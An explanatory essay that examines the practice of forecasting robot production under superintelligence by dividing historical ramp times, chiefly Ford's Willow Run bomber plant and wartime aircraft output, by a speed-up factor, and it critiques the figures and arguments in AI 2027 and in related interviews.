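# Dividing historical factory ramp times by a superintelligence speed-up factor

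## What does it mean to divide a historical ramp by a superintelligence factor?

A production ramp is the period from the decision to make a product to steady output at the target rate. For a car, an aircraft or a robot, much of that period passes before anything leaves the factory. Engineers settle the design and plan the line. Builders put up a new plant or refit an existing one, which is called conversion. Buyers order machines and parts, and the time between order and delivery is the lead time. During commissioning, engineers install the line and adjust it until it makes acceptable products. Output then climbs while cost and labour per unit fall, a pattern economists call the learning curve. Some of these steps can run at the same time. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is the critical path, and it sets the shortest possible time for the whole ramp.

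AI forecasters care about ramps because even a very intelligent AI system needs robots to do physical work, and factories have to build them. Some forecasters therefore ask how soon factories could produce millions of robots once superintelligence exists. Superintelligence here means an AI system that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task and runs in many fast copies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave nearly the same definition in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare and added that nobody has built such a system yet.

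So there is no record of a superintelligence running a factory. One way round the gap takes three moves. The forecaster picks a very fast ramp that humans managed, usually the conversion of car plants to aircraft production in the Second World War. This is the base case. Next comes a speed-up factor, a number that stands for how much faster the same job would go under superintelligent direction. Then the forecaster divides:

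time under superintelligence = human-run time ÷ speed-up factor

All the difficulty is in estimating the two inputs, the historical ramp time and the speed-up factor. The method's one advantage is that historical ramp times already include delays from late deliveries, botched plans and disputes between offices, which a forecast based on an engineer's ideal schedule would probably leave out.

### The factor of five and its premises

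*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known use of the method. It is a month-by-month scenario of AI development with two endings. In the ending where the leading AI company keeps racing, the United States and China set up special economic zones during 2028, with AI as central planner, and the zones are making a million new robots a month by the end of that year. In the ending where the company slows down to fix its AI, it starts buying and converting car plants in February 2028, and production is projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

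According to the passage, American plants build about a million cars a month, so a company that converted a tenth of them might make 100,000 robots a month. The mid-year projection is ten times that, a million a month. The two figures may be compatible, since a robot weighs far less than a car and the projection also includes autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment, but the passage doesn't explain how to get from one to the other. A footnote acknowledges that no conversion of assembly lines in history has gone this fast.

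The speed-up factor appears in Appendix Q, on how fast a robot economy could grow. The base case there is very broad, covering the wartime conversion of whole economies, in which car factories switched to making planes and tanks, raw materials went to the military instead of consumers, and transport networks changed to match. The authors imagine a similar conversion, but "about 5x faster", orchestrated by a million superintelligences. They call this a reasonable guess that already allows for bottlenecks, and say they are very uncertain.

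The appendix gives no duration for the wartime switch, so a reader cannot do the division from it alone, but the scenario's dates provide a check. February to mid-year is four or five months, which at a factor of five implies a human-run conversion of 20 to 25 months. Alexander has elsewhere put the wartime conversion at three years, which would require a factor of seven to nine to fit into the same period. The racing ending is closer to the stated factor of five, since it leaves roughly half a year between the zones and the million robots.

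The factor of five also covers only the conversion. Kokotajlo and colleagues use other comparisons for the later growth, when robots help to build better factories that make better robots. One is their rough estimate that a car plant today needs less than twelve months to produce roughly its own weight in cars. From these comparisons they arrive at a doubling time (the time in which output, or the stock of robots, doubles) of about a year for the robot economy on its own, and less while it can trade with the human economy.

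The speed-up factor depends on several premises. An arms race creates the political will, and governments waive the usual rules inside the zones. The fictional company can easily afford the plants it needs, since it is worth $10 trillion and can buy them with a fraction of a percent of its equity, and their owners are eager to sell. A working robot design exists or nearly does, because by 2027 firms such as Tesla have built large robot fleets and the plants to make them. Most importantly, superintelligence directs the work at every level, from tracking every supplier to instructing individual workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses.

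At the start of the ramp, the workers are human. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how AI could speed up physical production, treats "AI-directed human labour" as a separate stage that comes before fully autonomous robot factories. The speed-up factor for the start of the ramp must therefore reflect how much better direction can help people who lift, weld and drive at ordinary human speed. It can't include gains from robots that the ramp has yet to produce.

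The estimate assumes an arms race, so it does not apply to the scenario in the AI Futures Project's later work, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). *AI 2040* stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their notes on a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development in place of a breakneck race. A slow robot ramp under this plan would not mean the group had retracted the factor, because the governments hold development back on purpose. The default arrival date of 2030 affects when a ramp could start but not how long it would take. Whether the group would still divide by five, given a race, is an open question.

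### Three years divided by three

On the day *AI 2027* came out, in April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, a blogger, explained it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Alexander said that he and Kokotajlo had argued over the claim that factories could be making a million robots a month about a year after the superintelligences set out to build them. He called it an amazing scale-up and estimated that Tesla makes about a quarter as many cars. Kokotajlo replied that the difference was only a factor of four, and that Tesla is a single company.

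Alexander reasoned that an AI company that wanted car plants could buy them, since OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. The remaining question was how fast it could convert them. The fastest conversion the authors had found was the wartime one from cars to bombers, which took about three years from the first decision to the point where the factories were producing a bomber an hour. Alexander thought that a superintelligence, helped by a government in a hurry, could avoid many of the mistakes that people made, and that "if everything goes right" the job might go three times faster, which would cut the three years to one.

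Appendix Q uses a different calculation. Its factor of five would cut Alexander's three years to a little over seven months, and the base case would have to last five years for that factor to give one year. Alexander also divides the length of one type of conversion, with a stated start and finish, while Appendix Q applies its factor to the mobilisation of a whole economy. One could defend both factors if whole economies had more slack for a superintelligence to remove than bomber plants did, but neither source includes this argument. The conditions attached to the factors make the mismatch look worse. Appendix Q's five is supposed to be a reasonable guess after bottlenecks, while Alexander's more cautious factor of three is what Alexander expects if everything goes right.

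His version has the advantage that its assumptions are easy to see. It assumes that the whole programme takes as long as converting one plant, and that the number of plants determines the volume. Reaching a million robots a month then takes no longer than reaching a bomber an hour, provided that the buyer has enough plants. This holds if many plants can convert at once without delaying each other, but they may well cause delays if they all order the same machines from the same few makers.

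Patel also objected that the bombers of the 1940s were much less sophisticated than humanoid robots. Alexander answered that the factories that made them were also much less sophisticated than a car factory today. That is a fair reply, but the three years apply to robots only if the product and the factory have advanced by about the same amount, and Alexander gave no measurement of either.

Later in the same conversation, Kokotajlo also applied the "one year" to a different milestone. He asked Patel how long it would take to reach a robot economy that could carry on if every human died. Patel guessed 2040, and Kokotajlo summed up their disagreement as ten years against one. The bomber calculation supports only the claim about making a million robots a month, which is a far less demanding milestone than an economy that can run without humans.

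### Durations and growth rates

Kokotajlo had worked through a version of the estimate a few months earlier, and there he started from a rate of growth. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a set of rough calculations, had estimated that converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots a year within five years, "though it could also take much longer". Todd put current output at perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. (Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* implies a newer figure of about 17,000, which hardly changes a calculation on this scale.)

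In a January 2025 comment on that post, Kokotajlo first imagined a world without superintelligence in which everyone treats humanoid robots as the key to winning a war. After a quick look at the historical data, he judged that combat aircraft output had grown tenfold in one to two years early in the war, then slowed to roughly doubling every year. He therefore used tenfold growth per year as his rate for a human-run ramp. At that rate, production would rise from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years.

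He then added superintelligence, which he imagined might need a week to study the records of the leading car and robot companies and plan how to refit existing factories. Carrying out the plan might take six months and raise output to about a million robots a year. That is a hundredfold increase in half a year, or four times the human-run pace measured in powers of ten. His overall guess was a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, which makes the whole path five times faster and requires faster growth in the second half of that year than in the first. He found a faster outcome easier to imagine than a slower one. He said that he should perhaps correct for biases that push the other way, but he left that correction out for the moment and hoped it would cancel out. Todd agreed that "another 5x speed-up sounds plausible", but thought that tenfold growth for five years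 running was a demanding assumption and noted that the wartime factories had not quite managed it.

Todd's remark is a stronger objection than its tone suggests. If robot output followed the pattern Kokotajlo himself described, with two years of tenfold growth and then a doubling every year, it would reach a million robots a year after two years. Reaching a billion would take ten more doublings, so the human-run path would take about twelve years in total. Dividing that by five gives nearly two and a half years rather than one.

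Later in the same discussion, Kokotajlo said that estimates of this kind, a human record adjusted upwards by a factor such as five, should count as a lower bound on speed wherever superintelligence is involved at every level. The true ramp could be much faster if the AI found a wholly different way to manufacture things. But the estimate is a lower bound only if humans could really achieve the base case. A base case that extends the pace of a war's best year or two to five years already includes some of the superintelligence's advantage before anyone applies the speed-up factor.

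Todd also worried that today's robots might be too clumsy for the jobs that hold up robot production, in which case human engineers might need many years to build the first 10,000 that are good enough. Kokotajlo replied that software seemed to him the main obstacle, and that a crude robot that wears out after a year and often needs charging would do. He may be right. Either way, the division applies only from the point when somebody has a product worth making in quantity.

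Dividing a duration by some factor is equivalent to multiplying the growth rate by that factor in the special case of steady exponential growth. If output grows by a fixed number of powers of ten per year, the time to a target is the number of powers of ten still to go divided by that rate, so a rate five times larger cuts the time to a fifth. "Five times faster" here multiplies the exponent, so a ramp that grew tenfold a year would grow 100,000-fold a year (10^5), not fiftyfold.

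Real ramps begin with a long stretch of zero output, so dividing the total ramp time by a speed-up factor gives a different result from multiplying the growth rate by it. For example, a three-year ramp might spend eighteen months on building and tooling, then eighteen on rising output. Dividing the whole ramp by three gives twelve months. Tripling only the growth rate leaves the first eighteen months unchanged and cuts the rest to six, for a total of twenty-four. Anyone who applies a factor estimated for one method to the other can be wrong by a factor of two without noticing.

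The ramp time also depends on the production target. *AI 2027* depicts a million robots a month, or twelve million a year. Kokotajlo's comment gives a billion a year, about eighty times as many, although both forecasts are for roughly one year. The table compares the base cases in months. The growth paths start from 10,000 robots a year, and the first row assumes, as Alexander does, that the bomber time also applies to robots.

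| Human-run path | Target | Human-run time | Divided by three | Divided by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber conversion, in Alexander's account | A million robots a month | 36 | 12 | 7 |
| Tenfold growth every year | A million robots a month | 37 | 12 | 7 |
| Tenfold for two years, then doubling yearly | A million robots a month | 67 | 22 | 13 |
| Tenfold growth every year | A billion robots a year | 60 | 20 | 12 |
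| Tenfold for two years, then doubling yearly | A billion robots a year | 144 | 48 | 29 |

The first two rows agree almost exactly, which lends some support to a human-run time of about three years for the smaller target, though both rest on a quick reading of the same war. In the rows below them, the choice of base case changes the answer more than the choice between speed-up factors of three and five. For a billion robots a year, assuming growth slows as it did in the war multiplies the time by 2.4, while lowering the speed-up factor from five to three multiplies it by less than 1.7.

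## How fast were the historical ramps?

The "bomber an hour" in Alexander's estimate refers to a single factory, Willow Run, which Ford built near Ypsilanti, Michigan, to make the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined heavy bomber. Consolidated Aircraft had designed the plane and was already making it in San Diego, so Ford's three years did not include designing it.

### Willow Run from plan to target

Henry Ford and his manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated in January 1941. They thought its methods were 35 years behind the car industry's, according to Don Sherman's timeline for a Michigan newspaper. Sorensen spent the night in his hotel room planning a $200 million factory with 100,000 workers that would finish a plane every hour, against a goal of one a day. Ford received a first contract, worth $3.4 million, in March, and 300 men began clearing a woodlot for the site. Builders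 broke ground on 18 April, according to an article in the archive of the Ann Arbor District Library, and poured the last concrete for the airfield on 4 December, three days before Pearl Harbor.

Accounts differ on when Willow Run completed its first bomber. The Washtenaw Voice (2021), a local college newspaper, puts it within 14 months of groundbreaking, which means June 1942 at the latest. Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987) dates the first completed B-24 to September 1942. The Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*, a statistical digest of the war, lists 24 B-24s from Willow Run in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. The plant reached its target in April 1944. That month, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, two nine-hour shifts working six days a week finished 453 aircraft in 468 hours, or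 one about every 62 minutes.

Alexander's figure of three years is about right. The ramp to April 1944 took 39 months from Sorensen's plan and 36 from groundbreaking. If anything, April 1944 is too early an end date, because a ramp ends at steady output and Willow Run averaged only 333 bombers a month over 1944, about three quarters of the April rate. Some of that shortfall may reflect falling demand, since by the spring of 1944 American factories were making more aircraft than the military could use, according to *World War II*, a history on the GlobalSecurity website.

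More than half of the 36 months came after the first bomber. Ford needed 14 to 17 months to get from bare ground to one finished aircraft, then another 19 to 22 months to reach a production rate of one an hour.

### What took so long

Ford's engineers began by redoing all of Consolidated's drawings. Consolidated had built planes in small numbers, and its foremen kept much of the necessary knowledge in their heads. The drawings covered only about four fifths of the aircraft, and some contradicted each other. Ford turned the 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. According to the Washtenaw Voice, this took four months, at five miles of blueprints a day.

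Ford then needed dies, the shaped blocks that stamp sheet metal into parts. The B-24 had 1,225,000 parts and required more than 30,000 dies, about as many as eight or nine car model changes would. About 900 people designed the tooling, working day and night, seven days a week. Ford made the controversial choice to use hard steel dies instead of soft metal ones, which people thought were gentler on aluminium. The steel dies turned out to be more precise and to last longer, but they were suited to a fixed design, and the B-24's design kept changing. The Army issued eight sets of design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, while Ford was still planning, and later changes slowed production and sometimes stopped it.

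Labour was the other large problem. The plant eventually needed more than 40,000 workers, and Ford, the federal government and several local officials assumed they would commute. The first public dormitories for bomber workers opened only in February 1943, almost two years after groundbreaking. That same month, a Senate committee began investigating Willow Run's production problems, and in April Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers. This history differs from what Alexander told Patel, which was that the builders put up the housing at the same time as the factory, "and then everything went very quickly".

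Alexander called the whole process a comedy of errors, and the housing blunder fits that description. Design changes are harder to blame on bad management, because many came from wartime testing and combat, whose results weren't available in early 1941. The accounts of Willow Run list the causes of delay but not how many months each one added. They show that a better planner could have saved time, but not that it could have saved two years out of three.

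### A new plant on a cleared woodlot

Ford brought people and methods from its car business to Willow Run, but the building, the airfield and most of the tooling were new, so the plant was not really a conversion. Alexander partly acknowledged this when he told Patel that the car companies produced new factories, though he went on to describe the process as conversion. Kokotajlo similarly said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that aircraft output grew "by orders of magnitude" in factories that used to make cars.

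The growth was real, but aircraft companies built most of the planes. By the Army's figures, Ford and General Motors assembled about 20,000 of the 299,000 military aircraft delivered between January 1940 and August 1945, or 7 percent. Car makers built over half of the aircraft engines, but when Ford began making Pratt & Whitney engines at its Rouge complex, its existing tools covered only a tenth of what the job required.

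A better match for the conversion in *AI 2027* is Eastern Aircraft, a division that General Motors formed in early 1942 from idle car plants. Its two New Jersey assembly plants delivered 26 aircraft in 1942, 2,546 in 1943 and 6,611 in 1944. In 1943 each of them roughly matched Willow Run in number of aircraft, despite starting about ten months later. They were making single-engined naval planes, much smaller than a B-24, to designs that were already in production. This suggests that two years may be a fairer base case than three for converting a plant to a simpler product. (Construction has also become faster in places: Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months.)

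### Aircraft output, year by year

Kokotajlo's comment on Todd's post has the other version of the base case, which is tenfold growth a year. This is easy to check from 1940 onwards with the Army's digest. For 1939, the table uses a rough figure of about 2,000 planes, inferred from the fact that Roosevelt's call in May 1940 for 50,000 planes a year was about 25 times the previous year's output. The GlobalSecurity history gives just under 6,000 for 1939, doubling in 1940, but its count probably includes civilian planes.

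| Year | Military aircraft | Multiple of previous year | Heavy bombers | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 2,000 | | | |
| 1940 | 6,028 | about 3 | 61 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 | 318 | 5.2 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 | 2,615 | 8.2 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 | 9,524 | 3.6 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 | 15,173 | 1.6 |

Total aircraft output never came near tenfold growth in a year. Heavy bomber output came closest, growing 8.2-fold in 1942, but it started from a few hundred planes and kept up that pace for only one year. Counting planes understates the early growth somewhat, because trainers fell from 45 percent of output in 1940 to 8 percent in 1944. The total weight of aircraft produced, which corrects for this, rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, an average of 2.3-fold a year.

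Kokotajlo first read the data as showing a tenfold rise in one to two years, then a doubling. That reading was more accurate than the rate he took from it. Excluding trainers, transports and communications planes, output rose 8.3-fold between 1940 and 1942 and then 2.2-fold in 1943, which is close to the slower end of his range. But a tenfold rise in two years is only 3.2-fold a year.

After 1940, total aircraft output grew at most about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, robot production would take six years to climb from 10,000 a year to a million a month, compared with three years at tenfold annual growth. A speed-up factor of five shortens the six years to about fifteen months, and a factor of three shortens them to two years. The bomber duration and the growth-rate method therefore no longer agree closely when the growth rate comes from the actual figures.

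The aircraft figures don't support the tenfold rate even without the last row of the table, because growth was already well below that rate in 1941, when demand far exceeded supply. There is good reason to ignore the last row. By 1944 the military had nearly all the planes it could use and factories were short of workers, so output levelled off for reasons that arguably wouldn't apply to robots.

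### When did the ramp begin?

American aircraft makers had been expanding for years before Ford cleared the land for its bomber plant. Britain ordered up to 250 bombers from Lockheed in 1938, a contract worth several times the company's annual revenue, and Lockheed doubled its workforce to fill it. French orders saved the engine maker Pratt & Whitney from near-bankruptcy and then paid for a new building that doubled its floor space. North American Aviation grew from 150 employees in 1935 to 3,400 in 1939, partly on British orders. By 1940, Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 planes and put $72 million into American aircraft factories. By one estimate, this investment brought the later expansion forward by a year.

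Early orders mattered a lot because production was slow to respond. The Army Air Forces had to forecast their needs far ahead because some items took up to two years to produce. Congress then appropriated about $12 billion for defence in the year after Roosevelt's call, about ten times the annual level of the 1930s. By Pearl Harbor, North American Aviation had 23,000 employees and six times its earlier factory space.

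Total American manufacturing output doubled between 1938 and 1941, before the country entered the war, according to Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023). This followed a steep recession, so some of the growth must have come from putting idle plants and workers back to work, which is easier than building new plants.

The start date therefore matters. Counting from Roosevelt's call instead of groundbreaking lengthens Willow Run's ramp from 36 months to 47. The aircraft industry's first big foreign orders came nearly six years before its output peaked in March 1944. For the whole-economy base case in Appendix Q, the longer count seems fairer. A forecaster who starts counting in 1941 should at least check that the robot industry would have a similar head start, with designs in production, suppliers expanding and large orders already placed.

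### Six demand shocks and two ways to measure them

Epoch AI compared output growth before and after six sudden jumps in demand, using the annual multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. The doubling times below, in months, are 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual multiplier). FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed.

| Case | Annual multiplier, before and after | Multiplier rose by a factor of | Doubling time in months, before and after | Doubling time fell by a factor of |
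|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 → 2.8 | 2.2 | 37 → 8 | 4.6 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 → 4.47 | 1.7 | 9 → 6 | 1.6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 → 1.91 | 1.4 | 30 → 13 | 2.3 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 → 4.65 | 4.7 | no growth → 5 | undefined |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 → 1.32 | 1.2 | 80 → 30 | 2.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 → 1.7 | 1.7 | no growth → 16 | undefined |

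Epoch concludes that demand shocks speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. The same fighter data also support a factor of 4.6, because doubling time fell from about 37 months to 8. Both factors are correct, but dividing a duration requires the 4.6. Epoch's 2.2 can't be compared directly with the five in *AI 2027* because they measure different quantities.

The larger number is also easy to misuse. Fighter output was growing slowly before the war, so its doubling time had room to fall a long way. American tank output was already growing quickly, and its doubling time fell by a factor of only 1.6. Epoch assumes that humanoid production will be doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that growth by 2.2 gives 5.6-fold a year, while dividing the doubling time by 4.6 gives about seventyfold, far faster than anything in the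 record. For an industry that is already growing fast, the growth rate reached after each shock is probably a better guide than how much growth sped up. In the Second World War cases, that rate ranged from 1.9-fold to 4.65-fold a year, less than half of Kokotajlo's tenfold.

Two of the entries need care. In the Army's figures, fighter output grew by at most 2.6-fold in any year after 1940, so Epoch's 2.8 probably includes 1939 or uses a different count. The 1.32-fold growth in the drone row is harder to explain, because Epoch also notes that FPV production rose from artisan workshops to over two million a year. That multiplier looks more like the growth of the drone industry as a whole, which made about 16 million drones in 2025 and has been doubling every 33 months.

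Kokotajlo used the same war as his second example for 80,000 Hours. He said Ukraine makes several million drones a year and imagined that it had made perhaps a few hundred at the start. Going from 300 to three million in three and a half years would mean growth of about fourteenfold a year, faster than his assumed rate for robots. But the starting figure is a guess, and growth from a few hundred hand-built units is weak evidence of how fast an industry already making thousands can grow. Drones are also simple products that need no purpose-built factory.

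A new industry can take years to build even when its growth rates look impressive. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber, a danger many people had foreseen, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. Even with enormous government funding, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

Epoch does not claim to know whether robot production would ramp up faster or slower than in these cases. Machines that could do most manual work might create far more demand than any war, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Either way, a wartime base case already includes the effect of urgency, so a forecaster who divides by a superintelligence factor should not count it again.

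### Choosing the fastest case

Picking the fastest case, as Alexander did, makes some sense, since a superintelligence could presumably copy the best human practice. But the fastest of many projects usually had special advantages, and often some luck, and the next project may have neither. Nearly all wartime aircraft contracts covered the manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee, and by the end of the war the government owned about 90 percent of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity. Willow Run also had Sorensen, one of the most experienced production managers alive. If part of the speed-up factor comes from replacing ordinary managers with brilliant ones, Willow Run's ramp time already includes some of that gain.

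The same Army tables include plants that barely got started. Higgins in New Orleans delivered two transport planes, and Fisher Body in Cleveland delivered about a dozen fighters. Cancelled orders explain at least some of these results, so they aren't all slow ramps. Still, a forecaster who looks only at famous successes will miss programmes that ended before reaching volume, and a robot programme could end that way too.

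Willow Run may not even be the fastest case. In 1943 Consolidated's San Diego plant, whose methods had so unimpressed Ford and Sorensen, delivered 2,345 B-24s against Willow Run's 1,291. Ford pulled ahead only in 1944, with 3,991 against 2,450. San Diego had a head start of several years, so this isn't a fair race, but it does suggest a trade-off. Ford spent its first years on tooling for a very high rate, while Consolidated kept delivering planes with methods that needed less preparation. Someone who wants 100,000 robots as soon as possible might do better to copy San Diego. (Smithsonian magazine's *How Detroit Went from Motor City to the Arsenal of Democracy* credits Willow Run with more than 8,600 bombers in total, against 6,792 in the Army's count. The higher figure probably includes kits that other plants assembled.)

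### Output rose while productivity fell

The economic historian Alexander Field (2023) argues in *The Decline of US Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948* that American manufacturing became less productive during the war, contrary to the usual story that industry learned to make everything faster and better. He finds that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, a loss of almost a fifth over the longer period. Output rose anyway because the country put many more workers and machines into production.

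Field blames sudden and temporary changes in what factories made, the behaviour that shortages encouraged, and the loss of supplies to enemy action. Shortages, for example, gave manufacturers good reason to hoard materials that others needed. *Economics of the Second World War*, the introduction to a collection of papers, summarises the first cause as a shift of production into industries with little or no experience of the work. Individual plants did learn, and labour per aircraft fell as output accumulated. Field argues that attention to this learning has hidden the losses elsewhere.

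In his reply to a symposium on his book, *The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization for the Second World War*, Field says that most readers find his argument persuasive but that the economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical. Field puts the most weight on a comparison of 1941 with 1948, between which productivity fell by an average of 1.4 percent a year. This comparison avoids having to value bombers and tanks that never sold on an open market, but it is less direct evidence about the war years, which are the ones that matter for a ramp. Field's earlier paper, *WWII and Potential Output*, argues that the wartime mix of products and costs was unique to the period and would never recur, which is a reason not to use it as a base case.

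If Field is right, the wartime ramps suffered from hoarding, shortages and badly matched production, which a superintelligence might have reduced through better coordination. But his finding also means that the speed of the ramps depended on huge additions of labour and equipment, which better plans don't supply by themselves. Switching car plants to robots would be another sudden change of product, with the same inexperience at the start. However, a company that expected to make robots for decades would have more reason to build its plants and train its workers properly than wartime manufacturers, who knew that demand for bombers would end with the war.

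## Why would superintelligent planning be three to five times faster?

Nobody has measured either factor. Kokotajlo and Alexander arrived at them by asking what separates a great industrial manager from a good one, and how much further a mind better than both could go with the same factories and workers. Their interviews contain an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The best industrial managers get things built much faster than other very good managers, so human ability at this task has not hit a ceiling.
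2. A superintelligence would be ahead of the best manager by at least as much as the best manager is ahead of the others.
3. It would run as something like a million fast copies, enough for one to watch each part or each worker.
4. It would learn more than people do from each trial.
5. Even the fastest wartime ramp was full of avoidable mistakes.

The same ramp would therefore take between a fifth and a third of the time. Alexander bases his factor of three mostly on the mistakes, and Kokotajlo bases his factor of five mostly on the comparison between managers.

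### Twice as fast as Musk

Kokotajlo explained the factor of five in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The ability he cares about is how fast someone can transform an economy when there is plenty of political will, and he admitted that he had no data on it. But he thought it fairly clear that people like Elon Musk build factories much faster than an average professional manager does. He also thought that human ability in general seems to have a heavy tail, meaning that the best people are a lot better than those at the 90th percentile, who are noticeably better than those in the middle. He reasoned that if Musk is twice as fast as other top industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

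Multiplying two by two gives four, and the "at least" presumably explains why the estimate goes higher. This is reasonable for a guess, but the inputs could easily have been different. Kokotajlo has also guessed that SpaceX moves about five times faster than Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, and that superintelligence would be at least as far above Musk as Musk is above his typical competitors. With fives instead of twos, the same argument makes a superintelligence 25 times faster than a typical competitor.

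The result also depends on who ran the base case. If Sorensen was the Musk of his day, Willow Run's time already includes the first step, and only the step from the best human to superintelligence remains. The factor is then two, or five with the larger guess. This reasoning can therefore support any factor from two to 25. Five looks reasonable and is in the lower half of that range.

### Is there room above the best?

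A gap between good managers and the best one shows that the good ones were not at the limit, but not that the best one was also below it. Kokotajlo needs a further premise, and a decent candidate is that people close to a limit tend to perform about equally well. All eight finalists in the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics finished within 0.12 seconds of each other because they were all near the limit of how fast humans can run. Top industrial managers are apparently not that hard to tell apart, which suggests that even the best of them are not that close to a limit.

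This is evidence, but it is weaker for the length of a project than for most other things. Suppose a ramp includes 12 months of work that no manager can shorten. A good manager adds 24 months of delay and the best manager adds six, so they take 36 and 18 months, which is Kokotajlo's twofold gap. A perfect manager would still take 12 months, only 1.5 times faster than the best. Now suppose that only three months are fixed, and the good and best managers again take 36 and 18. A perfect manager would be six times faster than the best. We can't tell from the gap between managers which case we are in, so someone has to find out how much of the ramp is fixed.

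When an interviewer raised similar worries about regulation and other mundane obstacles, Kokotajlo replied that the historical examples had all those bottlenecks too, and that people overcame them with time and effort. If a superintelligence overcomes bottlenecks faster than people do, he argued, the forecaster should just apply the multiplier. He would make an exception for a bottleneck that even superintelligence couldn't get around, but he didn't think any of the minerals people had suggested to him came close to qualifying. He is right that a historical duration already contains its bottlenecks. But dividing the whole duration by five also assumes that the bottlenecks shrink, on average, as much as everything else, and the heavy tail gives no reason to believe that.

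### SpaceX and Blue Origin

SpaceX and Blue Origin are the main real-world evidence for the heavy tail. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, and its small Falcon 1 rocket reached orbit in September 2008 on the fourth attempt. Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, and it first reached orbit in January 2025 with its New Glenn rocket. SpaceX took about six and a half years and Blue Origin took a little over 24, a ratio of just under four. SpaceX was clearly faster, even though Blue Origin had a two-year head start and a much richer founder.

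Still, the companies pursued different goals at different times. Blue Origin spent its early years as a small research outfit, then concentrated on New Shepard, which carries passengers and experiments to the edge of space and back. SpaceX aimed for orbit from the start and needed paying customers, and in 2006 NASA agreed to help pay for its cargo craft. SpaceX's Falcon 1 could lift a few hundred kilograms to orbit, while Blue Origin designed New Glenn to lift 45 tonnes.

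September 2016 is a better starting point, because both companies unveiled a giant rocket that month. SpaceX's, now called Starship, made its first full launch in April 2023 and broke up about four minutes into the flight. Blue Origin's New Glenn first flew 21 months later and reached orbit. From announcement to first launch, SpaceX took 79 months and Blue Origin 100, a ratio of about 1.3. This comparison is probably unfair to SpaceX, since Starship is much larger and more ambitious. Counting launches would be unfair to Blue Origin, since in 2024 SpaceX launched more than 130 rockets to orbit and Blue Origin launched none. Depending on the measure chosen, comparing the two companies can give a factor of two, four or a hundred.

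Musk's ability explains only part of the ratio, whatever its size. Funding, goals, staff and luck explain some of the rest. He is also only one example, and people picked him afterwards because his company did so well.

Alexander prefers to compare SpaceX with NASA. He told Patel that in 2000 nobody would have expected a private company with fairly limited resources to move two to five times faster than NASA. Patel replied that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments, which kept failing in ways nobody expected, to get from a small rocket to a really big one. Both points are correct, since SpaceX moved faster than its rivals but still took much longer than a one-year ramp. Patel's point applies less to ordinary robots, because several companies already make them.

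### A copy for every part

Alexander has a theory of why SpaceX is fast, and it doesn't require Musk to be a genius. Musk goes from worker to worker asking what each part is for and whether it could go faster. The limit is the number of hours in his day. A rocket's supply chain has perhaps 10,000 parts, and one man can push on only a few of them, but a superintelligence could assign a full-time copy to each. (Patel's summary was that the superintelligence needn't even be smart, since it just yells at every worker.)

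This oversimplifies rocketry, but attention is scarce in large projects, and a problem with one part can go unsolved for weeks because the person who could solve it is busy elsewhere.

Extra attention shortens a delay only if a lack of attention caused it. If the only maker of a bearing is already running its machines day and night, a copy that watches the order full-time won't make it arrive sooner.

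Patel also doubted that anyone, human or AI, would know how to run an organisation of a million fast copies, even if they all wanted the same thing. He guessed that it might take five years to work out, while *AI 2027* allows six to eight months. Kokotajlo answered that copies running at 50 times human speed would live through 250 years of experience in five years. Alexander compared the job to starting a business with a hundred close friends who agree on everything and would never betray each other. These are good answers for work inside a data centre, but on a factory floor the copies would spend most of their time waiting for human machinists to finish their work.

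### Learning from fewer trials

Kokotajlo told Patel that a superintelligence's biggest advantage would be how much it learns from each experiment, rather than its numbers or speed. If progress depends on learning by doing, a planner that needs fewer experiments to learn the same amount will progress faster. For example, a production line that needs twenty week-long trial runs, one after another, would need only ten, each still a week long, if the planner learned twice as much from each run.

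His evidence is that small AI start-ups with a clear vision and a few excellent researchers have repeatedly beaten giant companies that could afford far more experiments. Alexander added that some people choose experiments better than others, and that better simulations would replace some experiments. Patel thought that a lot of progress comes from tinkering, such as when someone at a chip plant happens to find a better way to run a process.

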